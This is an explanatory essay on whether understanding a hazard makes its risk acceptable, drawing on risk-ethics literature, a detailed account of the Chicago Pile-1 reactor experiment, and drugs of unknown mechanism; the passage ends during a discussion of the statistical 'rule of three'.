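# Does understanding a hazard make it acceptable? Knowledge, control and the risks of new technologies

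## The argument from understanding to acceptability

People who build or run a dangerous technology often defend it by saying that they understand it and can control it. Engineers have made this argument for dams, household gas and nuclear reactors, including the first, Chicago Pile-1, and it now comes up in disputes over advanced artificial intelligence. The argument concludes that other people should accept a hazard because some people understand it, which follows only if many other things are also true.

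Mains electricity is a familiar hazard that engineers understand. They know that current through the chest can stop the heart, and roughly which currents are dangerous, so they insulate the wires and fit fuses and breakers that cut the supply when something goes wrong. Even so, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, gave a figure of 40 deaths a year in the home in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), or about one chance in a million per person per year. HSE judged that a risk of this size does not lead people to change their ordinary behaviour, provided they get some benefit and someone takes proper precautions. Hardly anyone wants households to give up electricity, and most people, if asked why, would say something like "we know how it works and how to make it safe".

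That answer leaves out other points in electricity's favour. The person who runs the risk also gets the light and the heat. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) adds that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, through uses such as heating, lifts and life-support machines. It is not obvious how much of the case for electricity rests on understanding and how much on facts like these.

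### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is a thing or process that can cause harm. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft technical standards, uses nearly the same wording. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, from National Academies Press, uses hurricanes as an example. A district that gets a severe hurricane once in 200 years faces the same hazard as one that gets an equally severe hurricane every 20 years, but one-tenth of the risk. Many safeguards also reduce risk without changing the hazard. Insulation, for example, lowers the risk from a live wire without changing its voltage.

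Probability and severity can be "taken together" by multiplying them, but the product can leave out morally relevant differences. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) separates four common uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expectation value, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Risk analysts mostly use the last. If 200 divers each face a 0.1% chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. Such figures are convenient because analysts can add them up across different kinds of accident. But a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die both come to one expected death, and Hansson points out that there can be moral reasons to take one more seriously than the other. It is safer to keep probability and severity as separate figures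 than to assume that equal products mean equally serious risks.

Residual risk is the risk left after accounting for all the safeguards. ISO/IEC say that every product has some, and they warn against careless use of the word "safe". The public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards, while the standards bodies use it to mean protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. This matters for anyone who argues that a hazard is acceptable because it is understood, since an estimate of residual risk can include only the hazards somebody has thought of.

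### Accepted, tolerable and acceptable

A risk is accepted when people put up with it. It is tolerable when those responsible for it may run it for its benefits, provided they keep it under review and reduce it where practicable. It is acceptable when those exposed have good reason to agree to it. We can observe whether people accept a risk, but whether it is tolerable or acceptable is a judgement that people can get wrong.

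Official definitions of "tolerable" and "acceptable" risk vary. For HSE, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for a benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further if possible, whereas an acceptable risk is one they will take "pretty well as it is". ISO/IEC treat the two terms as synonyms and define tolerable risk as the level that is accepted in a given context on society's current values, which comes close to equating "acceptable" and "tolerable" with "accepted". Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, gives a reason to distinguish what is accepted from what is acceptable. Policymakers tend to look at whether the public accepts a technology and can overlook its ethical side, above all where the risk crosses borders or falls on later generations, who cannot be surveyed.

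A dam illustrates the difference between accepted, tolerable and acceptable risks. HSE observed that any dam puts the people near it at risk, while people further away share the benefits. Suppose that some families live below an old dam whose spillway is too small. They know this, and they stay because they cannot afford to move. They accept the risk in the sense that they live with it, but it is not tolerable, because the owner could enlarge the spillway at reasonable cost and has not done so. If the owner then enlarges it, inspects the wall every year and keeps looking for improvements, the risk may well become tolerable. It may still not be acceptable, because the electricity goes to a distant city and nobody has consulted the families or offered them anything in return. They could reasonably refuse. A risk can also be acceptable but not accepted, since people offered fair terms for a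 very small risk may have good reason to agree and still say no.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Understanding: we know how the hazard causes harm.
2. Prediction: that knowledge tells us within what limits harm will not occur, or how probable it is.
3. Control: we can keep the technology within those limits.
4. Small residual risk: what remains is small beside the benefits and the alternatives.
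5. Entitlement: those who impose the risk may do so.

The conclusion is that the hazard is acceptable to those exposed. In conversation, people usually state Understanding and Control and leave the rest unsaid. The "we" in the first three premises refers to a fairly small group of builders, operators and perhaps their regulator, while the conclusion is about everyone exposed to the hazard.

People can understand a hazard correctly and still fail to predict its harm. Hansson describes an explorer about to enter an unexplored part of the jungle. She may know exactly how a snakebite kills, but she can only guess at the probability of being bitten, and the jungle may hold dangerous species that nobody has described. Hansson thinks decisions about new technologies are closer to this than to roulette, where a player can calculate the odds. Besides knowledge of a mechanism, a long record of outcomes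 might support a prediction.

Prediction does not provide Control either. Weather records can show how often severe hurricanes strike a coast, but nobody can keep a hurricane within limits. The prospects are better with machines, because designers can build limits into them. According to HSE, British nuclear stations have systems that shut the plant down if anyone tries to run a reactor outside its safe limits of pressure or temperature, and the operator cannot readily defeat these systems. HSE claimed this only for plant failures that designers had foreseen and provided for, so this control depends on prediction. It dealt separately with human error, as one of several factors that are hard to quantify. It concluded that good design could keep such factors from raising the probability of a large release of radioactivity as much as tenfold, and any smaller increase is part of the residual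 risk.

Calling a technology's residual risk small compares it with the alternatives, so the claim can become false even if the technology doesn't change. According to National Academies Press, people choose between options, each with its own risks and benefits, and never between risks alone. Chlorine rids drinking water of the organisms that cause typhoid, but it also reacts in the water to form chloroform and other carcinogens. Experts agree that these cause fewer deaths than typhoid once did. Other ways to prevent typhoid exist, but their hazards were still poorly understood at the time of writing. If one turned out to be clearly safer, the small cancer risk from chlorine would be much harder to defend.

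Calling a risk small also requires saying for whom it is small. In the late 1990s the annual risk of death from gas, averaged over the whole population of Great Britain, was 1 in 1,510,000. HSE reported that figure but also described landlords who avoided the cost of simple safety checks and so put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE judged that public concern about such cases outweighed the average figure, and it responded with enforcement and publicity.

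Entitlement differs in kind from the other four premises because more engineering knowledge cannot supply it. Someone who endangers himself to make a fortune and someone who endangers a stranger for the same purpose may create risks of equal size, but Hansson argues that this does not make the two equally acceptable. On slides at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm where he worked, he lists among the "myths" of risk the idea that decisions should weigh total risks against total benefits, which leaves out who bears the risks and who receives the benefits.

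Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, proposes starting instead from everyone's prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, a right that holds unless something outweighs it. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of driving. Most people think it wrong to drive in a way that carries a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but permissible if the chance is 1 in a billion. If the right were absolute, nobody could drive. Because the right can be outweighed but still counts, those who impose a risk owe a justification, which might come from consent, a share in the benefits or a fair public decision. HSE, itself an expert body, wrote that final judgements on whether a risk is tolerable are not for experts alone and belong to the people who have to bear it.

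Regulators have sometimes tried to manage with fewer premises. HSE sorts their approaches into three pure types and finds each of them wanting as a universal rule:

- A technology-based rule asks only for state-of-the-art controls, which amounts to stopping at Control. Taken literally, it would have furniture factories install the clean-room equipment of a medicines plant.
- A utility-based rule weighs the cost of further precautions against their benefits. It sits closest to Small residual risk, and it puts no ceiling on what any one person may have to bear.
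- An equity-based rule gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, often as a numerical limit, and so takes up part of Entitlement. In practice it can push regulators towards worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality.

HSE's own framework combines the three.

### Three claims about understanding

"We understand it" can support at least three different claims, and it takes different evidence to refute each.

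The strong claim is that a hazard is acceptable if the builders understand it. A single hazard that was well understood but unacceptable would refute this, whichever of the later premises had failed. National Academies Press rejects a closely related claim, stating that "Understanding the risks is not enough" because a choice also depends on benefits and alternatives. A defender can try to rescue the strong claim by saying that nobody understands a technology until they can control it and have dealt fairly with the people it endangers. That makes the claim very hard to refute, but only by including all five premises in the meaning of "understanding". The claim is worth testing only if the word means what it means in the first premise.

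The necessity claim is that no hazard is acceptable unless it is understood. A counterexample would be a hazard that people have good reason to agree to although nobody knows how it would cause harm. The most likely counterexamples are cases where something else serves the purpose of Prediction. Before new particle accelerators start up, physicists have sometimes feared that the higher energies might create a new phase of matter that would swallow the Earth. Hansson reports that they set the fear aside because particles of the same or higher energy already strike the Earth constantly from outer space. Nobody had to work out how the catastrophe would unfold. Safety margins in ordinary engineering are a milder example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), engineers commonly build bridges to carry two or three times the largest load they expect, and such margins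 also protect against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

Defenders of the necessity claim have two replies. The first is that these cases do depend on understanding, whether of cosmic rays or of the loads on a bridge. The dispute then depends on whether knowing that a harm cannot exceed some bound counts as understanding the hazard. If it does, the necessity claim requires much less than it first seemed to. The second reply concerns novelty. Hansson imagines a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one. Even if scientists had answered every specific worry about it, he thinks it would not be irrational to refuse, because there may be harmful effects that nobody has thought of. He does not extend this to every decision, since almost any act might have some unforeseeable disastrous consequence. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that a supposed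 new form of water, "polywater", might convert all the natural water on Earth. Polywater turned out not to exist, but scientists might never have discovered this if they had obeyed the warning.

The weak claim is that understanding a hazard helps. Refuting it would take a pattern of cases in which better understanding left people no safer. A single disaster with a well-understood technology would not be enough, just as one death in a seat belt does not show that seat belts are useless. The general argument for the claim is that more complete knowledge makes decisions better informed, according to National Academies Press, though a well-informed decision can still impose an unacceptable risk.

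The evidence that might count against the weak claim is about confidence. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo syndrome" for the habit of treating decisions about technology like casino bets with known odds, and he warns that it can produce an illusion of control. The public may be open to a similar effect, since National Academies Press lists an understood mechanism and personal control among the conditions associated with less public concern. An announcement that experts understand a hazard could therefore make people less cautious whether or not it is true. But an illusion of understanding is a failure to understand, so it is a reason to distrust the announcement more than a reason to reject the weak claim. To refute the weak claim, a critic would need cases where people did understand the hazard and were worse off as a result, perhaps because the knowledge led them to run the technology harder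 or showed someone else how to do harm with it.

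## The first nuclear reactor, where the argument held

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1 (CP-1), in a squash court under the west stand of Stagg Field, a disused football ground at the University of Chicago. They first ran it on 2 December 1942 as part of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. The project needed reactors to make plutonium, and nobody had yet shown that a nuclear chain reaction could sustain itself.

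The "pile" was a stack of about 40,000 graphite bricks on a wooden frame, weighing some 385 tons, with 19,480 lumps of uranium metal and uranium oxide set into the bricks (Fermi, 1952, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*). It had no radiation shielding or cooling system, according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*.

The original plan was to run the pile in the Argonne Forest, outside the city. In the Nuclear Museum's *Norman Hilberry's Interview (1965)*, Hilberry, deputy to the Chicago laboratory's head, the physicist Arthur Compton, recalled that labour troubles delayed the building there. Compton went ahead at Stagg Field after Fermi assured him that his calculations ruled out a runaway reaction. He told neither General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, nor the S-1 Executive Committee, the scientists overseeing the bomb work. They found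 out while the pile was going up. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves and a panel that included the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer then took several days to satisfy themselves that the experiment posed little danger and rested on sound theory. People other than the builders therefore reviewed the risk, but only after Compton had chosen the site.

Compton did not ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins, for permission. WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project's Work In Chicago?* quotes the explanation in Compton's memoir: "The only answer he could have given would have been no". Compton thought that answer would have been wrong, so he took the responsibility himself.

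### Why the chain reaction grew slowly

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the pile, nuclei absorb others without splitting, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A bigger pile has a higher k because a smaller share of its neutrons escapes.

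If k is below 1, each chain of fissions dies out. At k = 1 the pile is "critical", and the reaction sustains itself at a steady level. Above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how far k exceeds 1 and how long a generation lasts.

Nearly all the neutrons from fission are prompt, meaning they come out within about a million-millionth of a second, according to *Critical Assemblies* (2021). About 0.65% are delayed. They come from the radioactive decay of the fragments of split nuclei and appear seconds or even a minute later. When k is between 1 and about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons cannot keep the chain reaction going on their own, so its growth has to wait for the delayed ones. Above that, the prompt neutrons are enough. The pile is then "prompt critical", and the reaction can double in a small fraction of a second.

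With every neutron absorber removed, CP-1 had a k of about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from criticality to prompt criticality. Each generation of neutrons was 0.06% larger than the last, so doubling took ln 2 ÷ 0.0006, or about 1,155 generations.

In a graphite pile, a prompt neutron takes roughly a thousandth of a second to slow down and cause another fission. If all the neutrons had been prompt, doubling would have taken 1,155 × 0.001 seconds, or about 1.2 seconds.

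Delayed neutrons are only 0.65% of the total, but they arrive about 13 seconds late on average, so they lengthen the average generation by 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds. A generation then lasts about 0.086 seconds instead of 0.001. This slows the growth by a factor of more than 80, so doubling takes about 99 seconds.

This rough figure falls between two that Fermi gave. He wrote that with all the absorbers out, the intensity doubled about every minute and the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. Physicists usually use "relaxation time" to mean the time to grow by a factor of 2.72, which would make the doubling time about 83 seconds. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, reproduced by Atomic Archive, instead defines it as the doubling time. Many later accounts say the reaction doubled every two minutes.

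The first run lasted 28 minutes. At one doubling every two minutes, that is 14 doublings, a rise of about 16,000-fold. With prompt neutrons alone and the same k, an equal rise would have taken about 16 seconds. The 16,000-fold figure is uncertain, because faster doubling would have produced a much larger rise over the 28 minutes, but the operators would still have had minutes to act.

### Finding the critical layer

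The builders added the bricks in layers and needed to know which layer would make the pile critical. Fermi had estimated k for his materials from smaller test piles, but applying those results to the full structure was difficult because he had to average over several grades of uranium and graphite and allow for the neutrons that would escape. So his team also measured the pile as it grew.

Each night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre. Neutrons made the foil radioactive, and in the morning the team measured its activity, A, which indicated how many neutrons were present. Uranium emits a few neutrons by itself, so they needed no other source.

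The measurement relies on a theoretical result about how A grows with the pile's effective radius R, a single number that represents its irregular shape. If the materials were only just good enough for an infinitely large pile to reach k = 1, A would grow in proportion to R², and R²/A would stay constant. With better materials, A grows faster than R² and in theory becomes infinite at the critical size, where R²/A falls to zero. Experimenters can therefore plot R²/A against the number of layers and extend the curve to zero to estimate how many layers the pile needs to become critical.

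Fermi's measurements included these:

| Layers built | R (cm) | A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 128 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 225 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 308 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 332 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 344 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

Between layers 51 and 54, R²/A fell by 15.5, or about 5.2 per layer. At that rate it would reach zero just before layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. A straight line through the readings for layers 15 and 29 reaches zero much earlier, at about layer 49. Because the curve flattens as the pile grows, someone who extended a straight line from the early readings would have expected criticality too soon and slowed down too soon, which is safer than slowing down too late.

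Well before the pile reached the layer at which it could go critical, the team put strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, into slots in it. They removed the strips once a day to make the measurement and, according to Reed (2020) in *Piles of piles*, kept them locked in place the rest of the time. They laid the 57th and last layer on the night of 1 December.

### The shutdown devices and the test

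The team had several ways to stop the reaction:

- Cadmium strips, which people slid in and out by hand. Any one of them was enough to take the pile below critical.
- Two weighted safety rods, which magnets or catches held outside the pile. Three neutron detectors, each with its own circuit, could release them, and they went in within about two seconds.
- A motor-driven regulating rod, which could run automatically and took about 20 seconds to go in.
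- An emergency rod on a rope tied to the balcony. Hilberry stood beside it with an axe, ready to cut the rope.
- A "liquid-control squad" of three men on a platform above the pile, who would flood it with a cadmium solution if the rods failed.

Accounts differ on whether the rod on the rope was one of the two safety rods. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Manhattan's critical moment* counts it separately.

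Fermi brought the pile to criticality in steps. At each step, the physicist George Weil pulled the last cadmium rod further out, and everyone watched a pen trace the neutron intensity on paper. While the pile was still below criticality, the trace rose after each step and then levelled off. Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* describes how Fermi pointed to where on the paper the pen would stop, and how it stopped there a few minutes later. Just after 11:35, an automatic rod slammed into the pile because its trip point was set too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

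At about 3:25 p.m., Fermi asked Weil to pull the control rod out another foot. He told Compton that the trace would now climb without leveling off, and it did. The pile reached a power of about half a watt. According to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, Fermi ended the run at 3:53 by ordering a safety rod in, but in his own report he attributed the shutdown to the automatic safety device.

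Hilberry said that Fermi had calculated in advance what the recorder should read at every position of the rod, and would have stopped if a reading had deviated. The team had also done experiments on the delayed neutrons, so they knew how quickly the intensity should rise. Hilberry saw no reason to expect a new phenomenon at the critical point, since a neutron inside the pile behaves the same way whether or not the pile is critical. He later recalled in Argonne National Laboratory's *Piglet and the Pumpkin Field* that he felt "silly as hell" with his axe. But he was speaking after the experiment had worked, and other people had been less sure.

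### What kept the pile safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, discuss the experiment in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A modern safety official, they note, would have found no containment building, inspectors or thick rulebooks, and would have seen bricks being stacked by young men who had dropped out of school and were waiting for the draft. They argue that Fermi's understanding of the process averted disaster, "not safety theater". He knew about exponential growth and about prompt and delayed neutrons, so he stopped at a neutron multiplication factor of 1.0006 and did not pull the rod out further to see what would happen.

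Yudkowsky and Soares are less exact when they describe the result of exceeding the 0.65% margin as an explosion. CP-1 could not have exploded like an atomic bomb because, as Reed explains, the reaction in such a reactor is far too slow, and the reactor would melt first. But burning graphite and melted uranium in the middle of Chicago would have been bad enough, and they describe that outcome too.

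They also say that Fermi could have been wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb were when it released about three times the energy they expected. Their example is an unknown effect that raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the number of neutrons climbed. At k = 1.02, the prompt neutrons alone would have doubled about every twentieth of a second. They could have doubled nearly 40 times in the two seconds that the safety rods needed, and a man with an axe would have been slower than the rods. The shutdown devices were fast enough for the reactor Fermi expected, but they could not have made up for every mistake about how it worked.

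One of his predictions was wrong. According to the Smyth report, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height needed on the most cautious estimates. The builders had planned for about 75 layers and stopped at 57. Part of the difference was deliberate, since they had allowed for more material than they expected to need. But the test piles had also given values of k that were too low, by about 0.003 or 0.004 according to Fermi.

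That was at least five times the amount by which CP-1 exceeded k = 1, and around half of the margin to prompt criticality. It was also in the dangerous direction, because the materials were more reactive than the team had thought. One layer beyond the critical point gave an excess of 0.0006. If each further layer had added as much, about ten more would have made the pile prompt critical, and the plan left room for 18. This is only a rough estimate, because the upper layers of a sphere are smaller and add less. Still, a team that built the whole sphere without taking measurements might have ended up with a pile that would become prompt critical once someone withdrew all the rods.

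Fermi's team avoided this because they measured as they built. They saw from the daily readings that the pile would become critical at an earlier layer than planned, and they changed the top of the pile to suit. They could interpret the readings only because they had a good theory. Someone who did not know what a chain reaction was might have seen the foil activity climb from 42 to 12,400 counts a minute and concluded that the pile was working well. Fermi had to know that there was a critical size and how the measurements would change as the pile approached it, but he did not have to know the exact size in advance.

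This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's main point, with the qualification that Fermi's understanding included knowing what he still had to measure. They use "safety theater" to criticize paperwork and inspection by people who do not understand what they are inspecting. The rods were a different kind of safety measure, though the phrase could obscure the difference. In an appendix to Fermi's report, the engineers who designed the controls wrote that an "initial lack of knowledge" about the pile's behaviour had led them to prepare a rather elaborate system, and Reed calls Fermi's approach "deliberate over-control". The team knew enough to choose devices that would work in the conditions they foresaw, and they added spares in case some failed.

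Fermi also kept the power low. On 12 December the team ran the pile at about 200 watts and stopped there to keep the radiation outside the building well below the dose then considered tolerable. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, low power spared him many of the complications of reactors large enough to be useful. His success is good evidence that he understood CP-1 as he ran it, but much weaker evidence that he would have understood a large power reactor equally well.

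### Which premises held

The team understood how a chain reaction grows, why it could run away and what would stop it. The advance estimate of the critical size was wrong, but the predictions that mattered on the day were those Fermi made from measurements of the finished pile, and these were right at every step. The operators could control the reaction because delayed neutrons made it slow enough to manage and because they stayed far below prompt criticality. They found the pile so easy to regulate by hand that they seldom used the automatic regulator.

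Any small remaining risk is harder to judge. Robert Rosner, a physicist at the University of Chicago, told WBEZ that "Today we know that there really was not a risk", but he doubted that the scientists fully understood this at the time and thought they were probably taking a chance. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the experiment a "gamble", and the Department of Energy quotes their description of "a possibly catastrophic experiment" in a densely populated area. These judgements are compatible, because the probability of disaster may have been very low even though nobody could be certain of that in 1942.

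The risk also has to be small compared with the alternatives, and the obvious safer alternative was to wait for the Argonne site. In early 1943 the team took CP-1 apart and rebuilt it there, with five feet of concrete around the sides and a cover of wood and lead on top. The new pile went critical on 20 March, so waiting would probably have delayed them by a few months at most.

A few months could matter a great deal in wartime. The scientists feared that Germany was ahead of them, and they could not know how little progress the German programme would make. Hilberry gave another reason for the hurry. DuPont, which was to build the plutonium plants, had insisted on a review of the whole project, and one of its executives had put the chance of success at no more than 1 in 100. The laboratory wanted to show the reviewers a working chain reaction. Either reason might justify the choice of site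 if the danger was as slight as Fermi believed, but if it was greater, impressing the reviewers looks like a poor reason to run the pile in a city.

Nobody established Entitlement. Groves's panel had the expertise to assess whether the experiment was dangerous and whether it would work, but its members could not agree to the risk on behalf of the people who lived near Stagg Field. According to Rosner, the project did not tell the mayor, Edward Kelly, or other city officials. Secrecy was a serious reason for not asking the public, but whether it was a good enough reason is a question about consent, which measurements of the pile could not settle. Compton expected the president to say no and avoided that answer by not asking him, though he may well have been right that a refusal would have been a mistake.

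## What counts as understanding a hazard

Fermi could predict how his reactor would behave at a control-rod position nobody had tried. Few people who use or approve a dangerous thing know it that well. A doctor who doesn't know how a drug works may prescribe it because thousands of patients have taken it safely. A quarry manager may know only that his explosives store holds too little to hurt anyone beyond the fence. Both might say they understand the hazard, but they have different kinds of knowledge, which fail in different circumstances.

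### Four states of knowledge

Causal understanding means knowing how a hazard produces harm well enough to predict its behaviour in untried conditions. A track record shows how often harm has occurred so far, but not why. A bounding argument shows that a harm cannot exceed some probability or size, even if its details are unknown. Ignorance here means not knowing what could go wrong.

Hansson suggests collecting statistics from accidents involving a certain make of car to find the probability that its airbag will fail in a collision. This works even if nobody knows why some airbags fail. He advises against relying on those statistics for a new model that differs significantly from the old one. An engineer who knew the cause of the failures could judge whether the redesign affected it, but someone with only the statistics would have to wait for more crashes.

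A bounding argument can set an upper limit on how large a harm could be. A tank that holds five tonnes of chlorine cannot release more than that, so a planner can know the largest possible leak without listing the ways the tank might break. Other bounding arguments limit the probability of a harm, such as the argument from cosmic rays that particle colliders will not destroy the Earth. Both kinds depend on their premises. The five-tonne limit, for example, no longer holds if someone parks a second full tank beside the first.

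One person can be in several of these states about the same thing. A paint manufacturer may understand how a solvent catches fire, know from its track record that it gives workers headaches, and have no idea what thirty years of exposure does to the liver. So the claim "we understand solvents" is too vague to assess unless the speaker names the harm.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

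The economist Frank Knight drew an older distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probability of a loss, and "uncertainty" for the rest. In one of his examples, a fairly constant share of champagne bottles burst in the cellar, so the producer can treat the breakages as a production cost. A businessman deciding whether to launch an unusual product has no large group of similar cases to count, so he can only form an opinion.

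Decision theorists adopted Knight's terms "risk" and "uncertainty". Hansson quotes a textbook definition of uncertainty as a situation where the probabilities are "completely unknown or are not even meaningful". Knight's "risk" differs from risk in the sense of probability combined with severity, because even an enormous danger is a risk in Knight's sense if somebody knows the odds.

A long track record can turn uncertainty into risk in Knight's sense without anyone understanding the causes. Conversely, a locksmith may know exactly how a burglar could open a certain lock but have no figure for the chance that one will try.

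Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, divides incomplete knowledge more finely. He asks how well founded the probabilities are and, separately, how well defined the possible outcomes are.

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities well founded** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities poorly founded** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

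Ambiguity, the least familiar of these, arises when people disagree about what counts as harm or how to compare one harm with another. Suppose field trials show precisely how many weeds a new herbicide removes from farmland. A farmer may see the result as the purpose of the product, while an ornithologist sees a loss of food for birds. Further trials would not settle their dispute, because the two already agree about the number of weeds.

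The European Environment Agency uses a similar scheme that leaves out the category of ambiguity. The sociologist Szerszynski reproduces it in *Emerging technologies and risk*, along with the action the agency recommends in each case. When people know both the impacts and their probabilities, they should reduce the known hazard. When they know the impacts but not the probabilities, they should still act to reduce the potential risk. When they know neither, they should try to anticipate surprises, detect them early and limit the damage, which in practice means long-term monitoring and keeping alternatives available.

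Since nobody can act on every unknown danger, Hansson proposes four informal criteria for deciding when to take the possibility seriously:

- Asymmetry: one option must be more uncertain than the other. Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war by some unforeseeable route, but so might not building it, so the possibility gives no reason either way.
- Novelty: unknown dangers come mainly from untested phenomena. A new substance released into the stratosphere is novel in a way that another bridge is not.
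- Limits in space and time: unknown effects matter less if they must stay local or end soon.
- Interference with complex systems in balance, such as ecosystems or the atmosphere, which people may be unable to restore after a major disturbance.

Hansson offers these criteria only as support for judgement, and they do not produce a probability. The third criterion connects ignorance with bounding arguments. If people can confine a new technology to one building and stop it at will, they have limited even the harms nobody has listed, provided those harms cannot spread beyond the building.

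### What understanding adds to a list of facts

A person can know many facts about a hazard and still not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference using the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding. For Elgin, to understand a topic is, roughly, to commit oneself to a "comprehensive, systematically linked body of information" about it. The information must be grounded in fact and allow inferences that go beyond the obvious, and the person must revise it in response to evidence.

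A tenant with a gas heater has memorised that gas needs air to burn properly, that burning it with too little air makes carbon monoxide, that carbon monoxide is poisonous and has no smell, and that the grille in his wall lets in air. In winter he tapes over the grille to stop the draught. Together, the facts he knows imply that he may poison himself, but he has not connected them. His neighbour knows the same four facts and leaves her grille open because she can work out what would happen if she closed it. She can avoid the danger this way even if she has never heard of anyone dying from it.

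Elgin's account also allows some false statements. She calls models and simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" when they are inaccurate but bring out something important. Whether a falsehood is "true enough" depends on what it is used for. Fermi's effective radius is an example, since no single number described the shape of his pile. It was accurate enough for predicting the critical layer, but it would have been useless for working out the radiation dose at one corner of the room.

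An account can be coherent and still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisational myths and over-polished safety documents may be highly coherent, sometimes because their writers left out awkward facts. Grounding in evidence therefore has to be a separate requirement, and a fluent explanation from a technology's builders is weak evidence that they understand it.

### Medicines of unknown mechanism

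On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a tumour from the man's neck. Surgeons in America and Europe took up ether within months, although nobody knew how it worked. Researchers have since found that general anaesthetics act on certain proteins in nerve cells, but they have not settled how this produces unconsciousness. Aspirin had been on sale for more than seventy years when, in 1971, the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body making substances called prostaglandins.

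Such drugs are still fairly common. In a 2012 paper, Gregori-Puigjané, Shoichet and colleagues estimated that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism of action.

These medicines are a problem for the necessity claim, that no hazard is acceptable unless it is understood. A patient in 1847 who needed a leg amputated could have the operation awake or under ether. She had very good reason to choose ether, and knowing how it acted on nerve cells would hardly have changed her decision.

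A defender of the claim can reply that the patient needed to know how ether does harm, not how it relieves pain. Doctors soon learned that too much ether stops a patient breathing, which is causal understanding of the main danger. This is a good reply, and it means that the 7% and 18% figures overstate the case against the necessity claim, because they count drugs whose intended effect is unexplained. But it covers only harms that doctors had identified. No theory available in 1847 could have ruled out a cancer appearing twenty years later, and patients were still right to take the ether.

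Knowing how a drug helps patients does not guarantee knowing its harms either. Vane's discovery helped explain why aspirin damages the stomach, since prostaglandins protect its lining. But it did not lead doctors to expect Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that they linked to aspirin in children around 1980.

Clinical trials now provide much of the safety evidence that would otherwise have to come from knowing how a drug works. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment. If many more people fall ill on the drug than chance would explain, the drug is probably the cause, even if nobody can say how. Researchers also start with a few dozen people before moving on to hundreds and then thousands, so an unexpected harm that appears early affects few people.

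Reversibility matters as much as the counting. An anaesthetist can turn down a gas when breathing weakens, and the patient then exhales what is left. Most people can stop taking a pill. An injury to one patient does not spread to the next, and doctors can withdraw the drug while nearly everyone who might have taken it is still unharmed. This limits the harm done while people learn about a medicine from its failures. It offers less protection when harm appears decades later or in a patient's children, because by then many others will have taken the drug.

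If "understood" means causally understood, the claim that a hazard must be understood to be acceptable is false, and ether is a counterexample. A weaker claim still holds, that people need some adequate basis for prediction, and a track record can provide one. How much a track record can prove is partly a question of arithmetic.

### What a record without failures can prove

Suppose a surgeon has done 100 operations of a certain kind and no patient has died. Her observed death rate is zero, but the true probability of death could be well above zero. Statisticians can put an upper limit on that probability.

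Let p be the probability of failure in each trial, and assume that p stays constant and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so long a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

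p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". At 95% confidence, the surgeon's 100 operations rule out only a death rate above about 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to doctors for samples larger than 30, when surgeons were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

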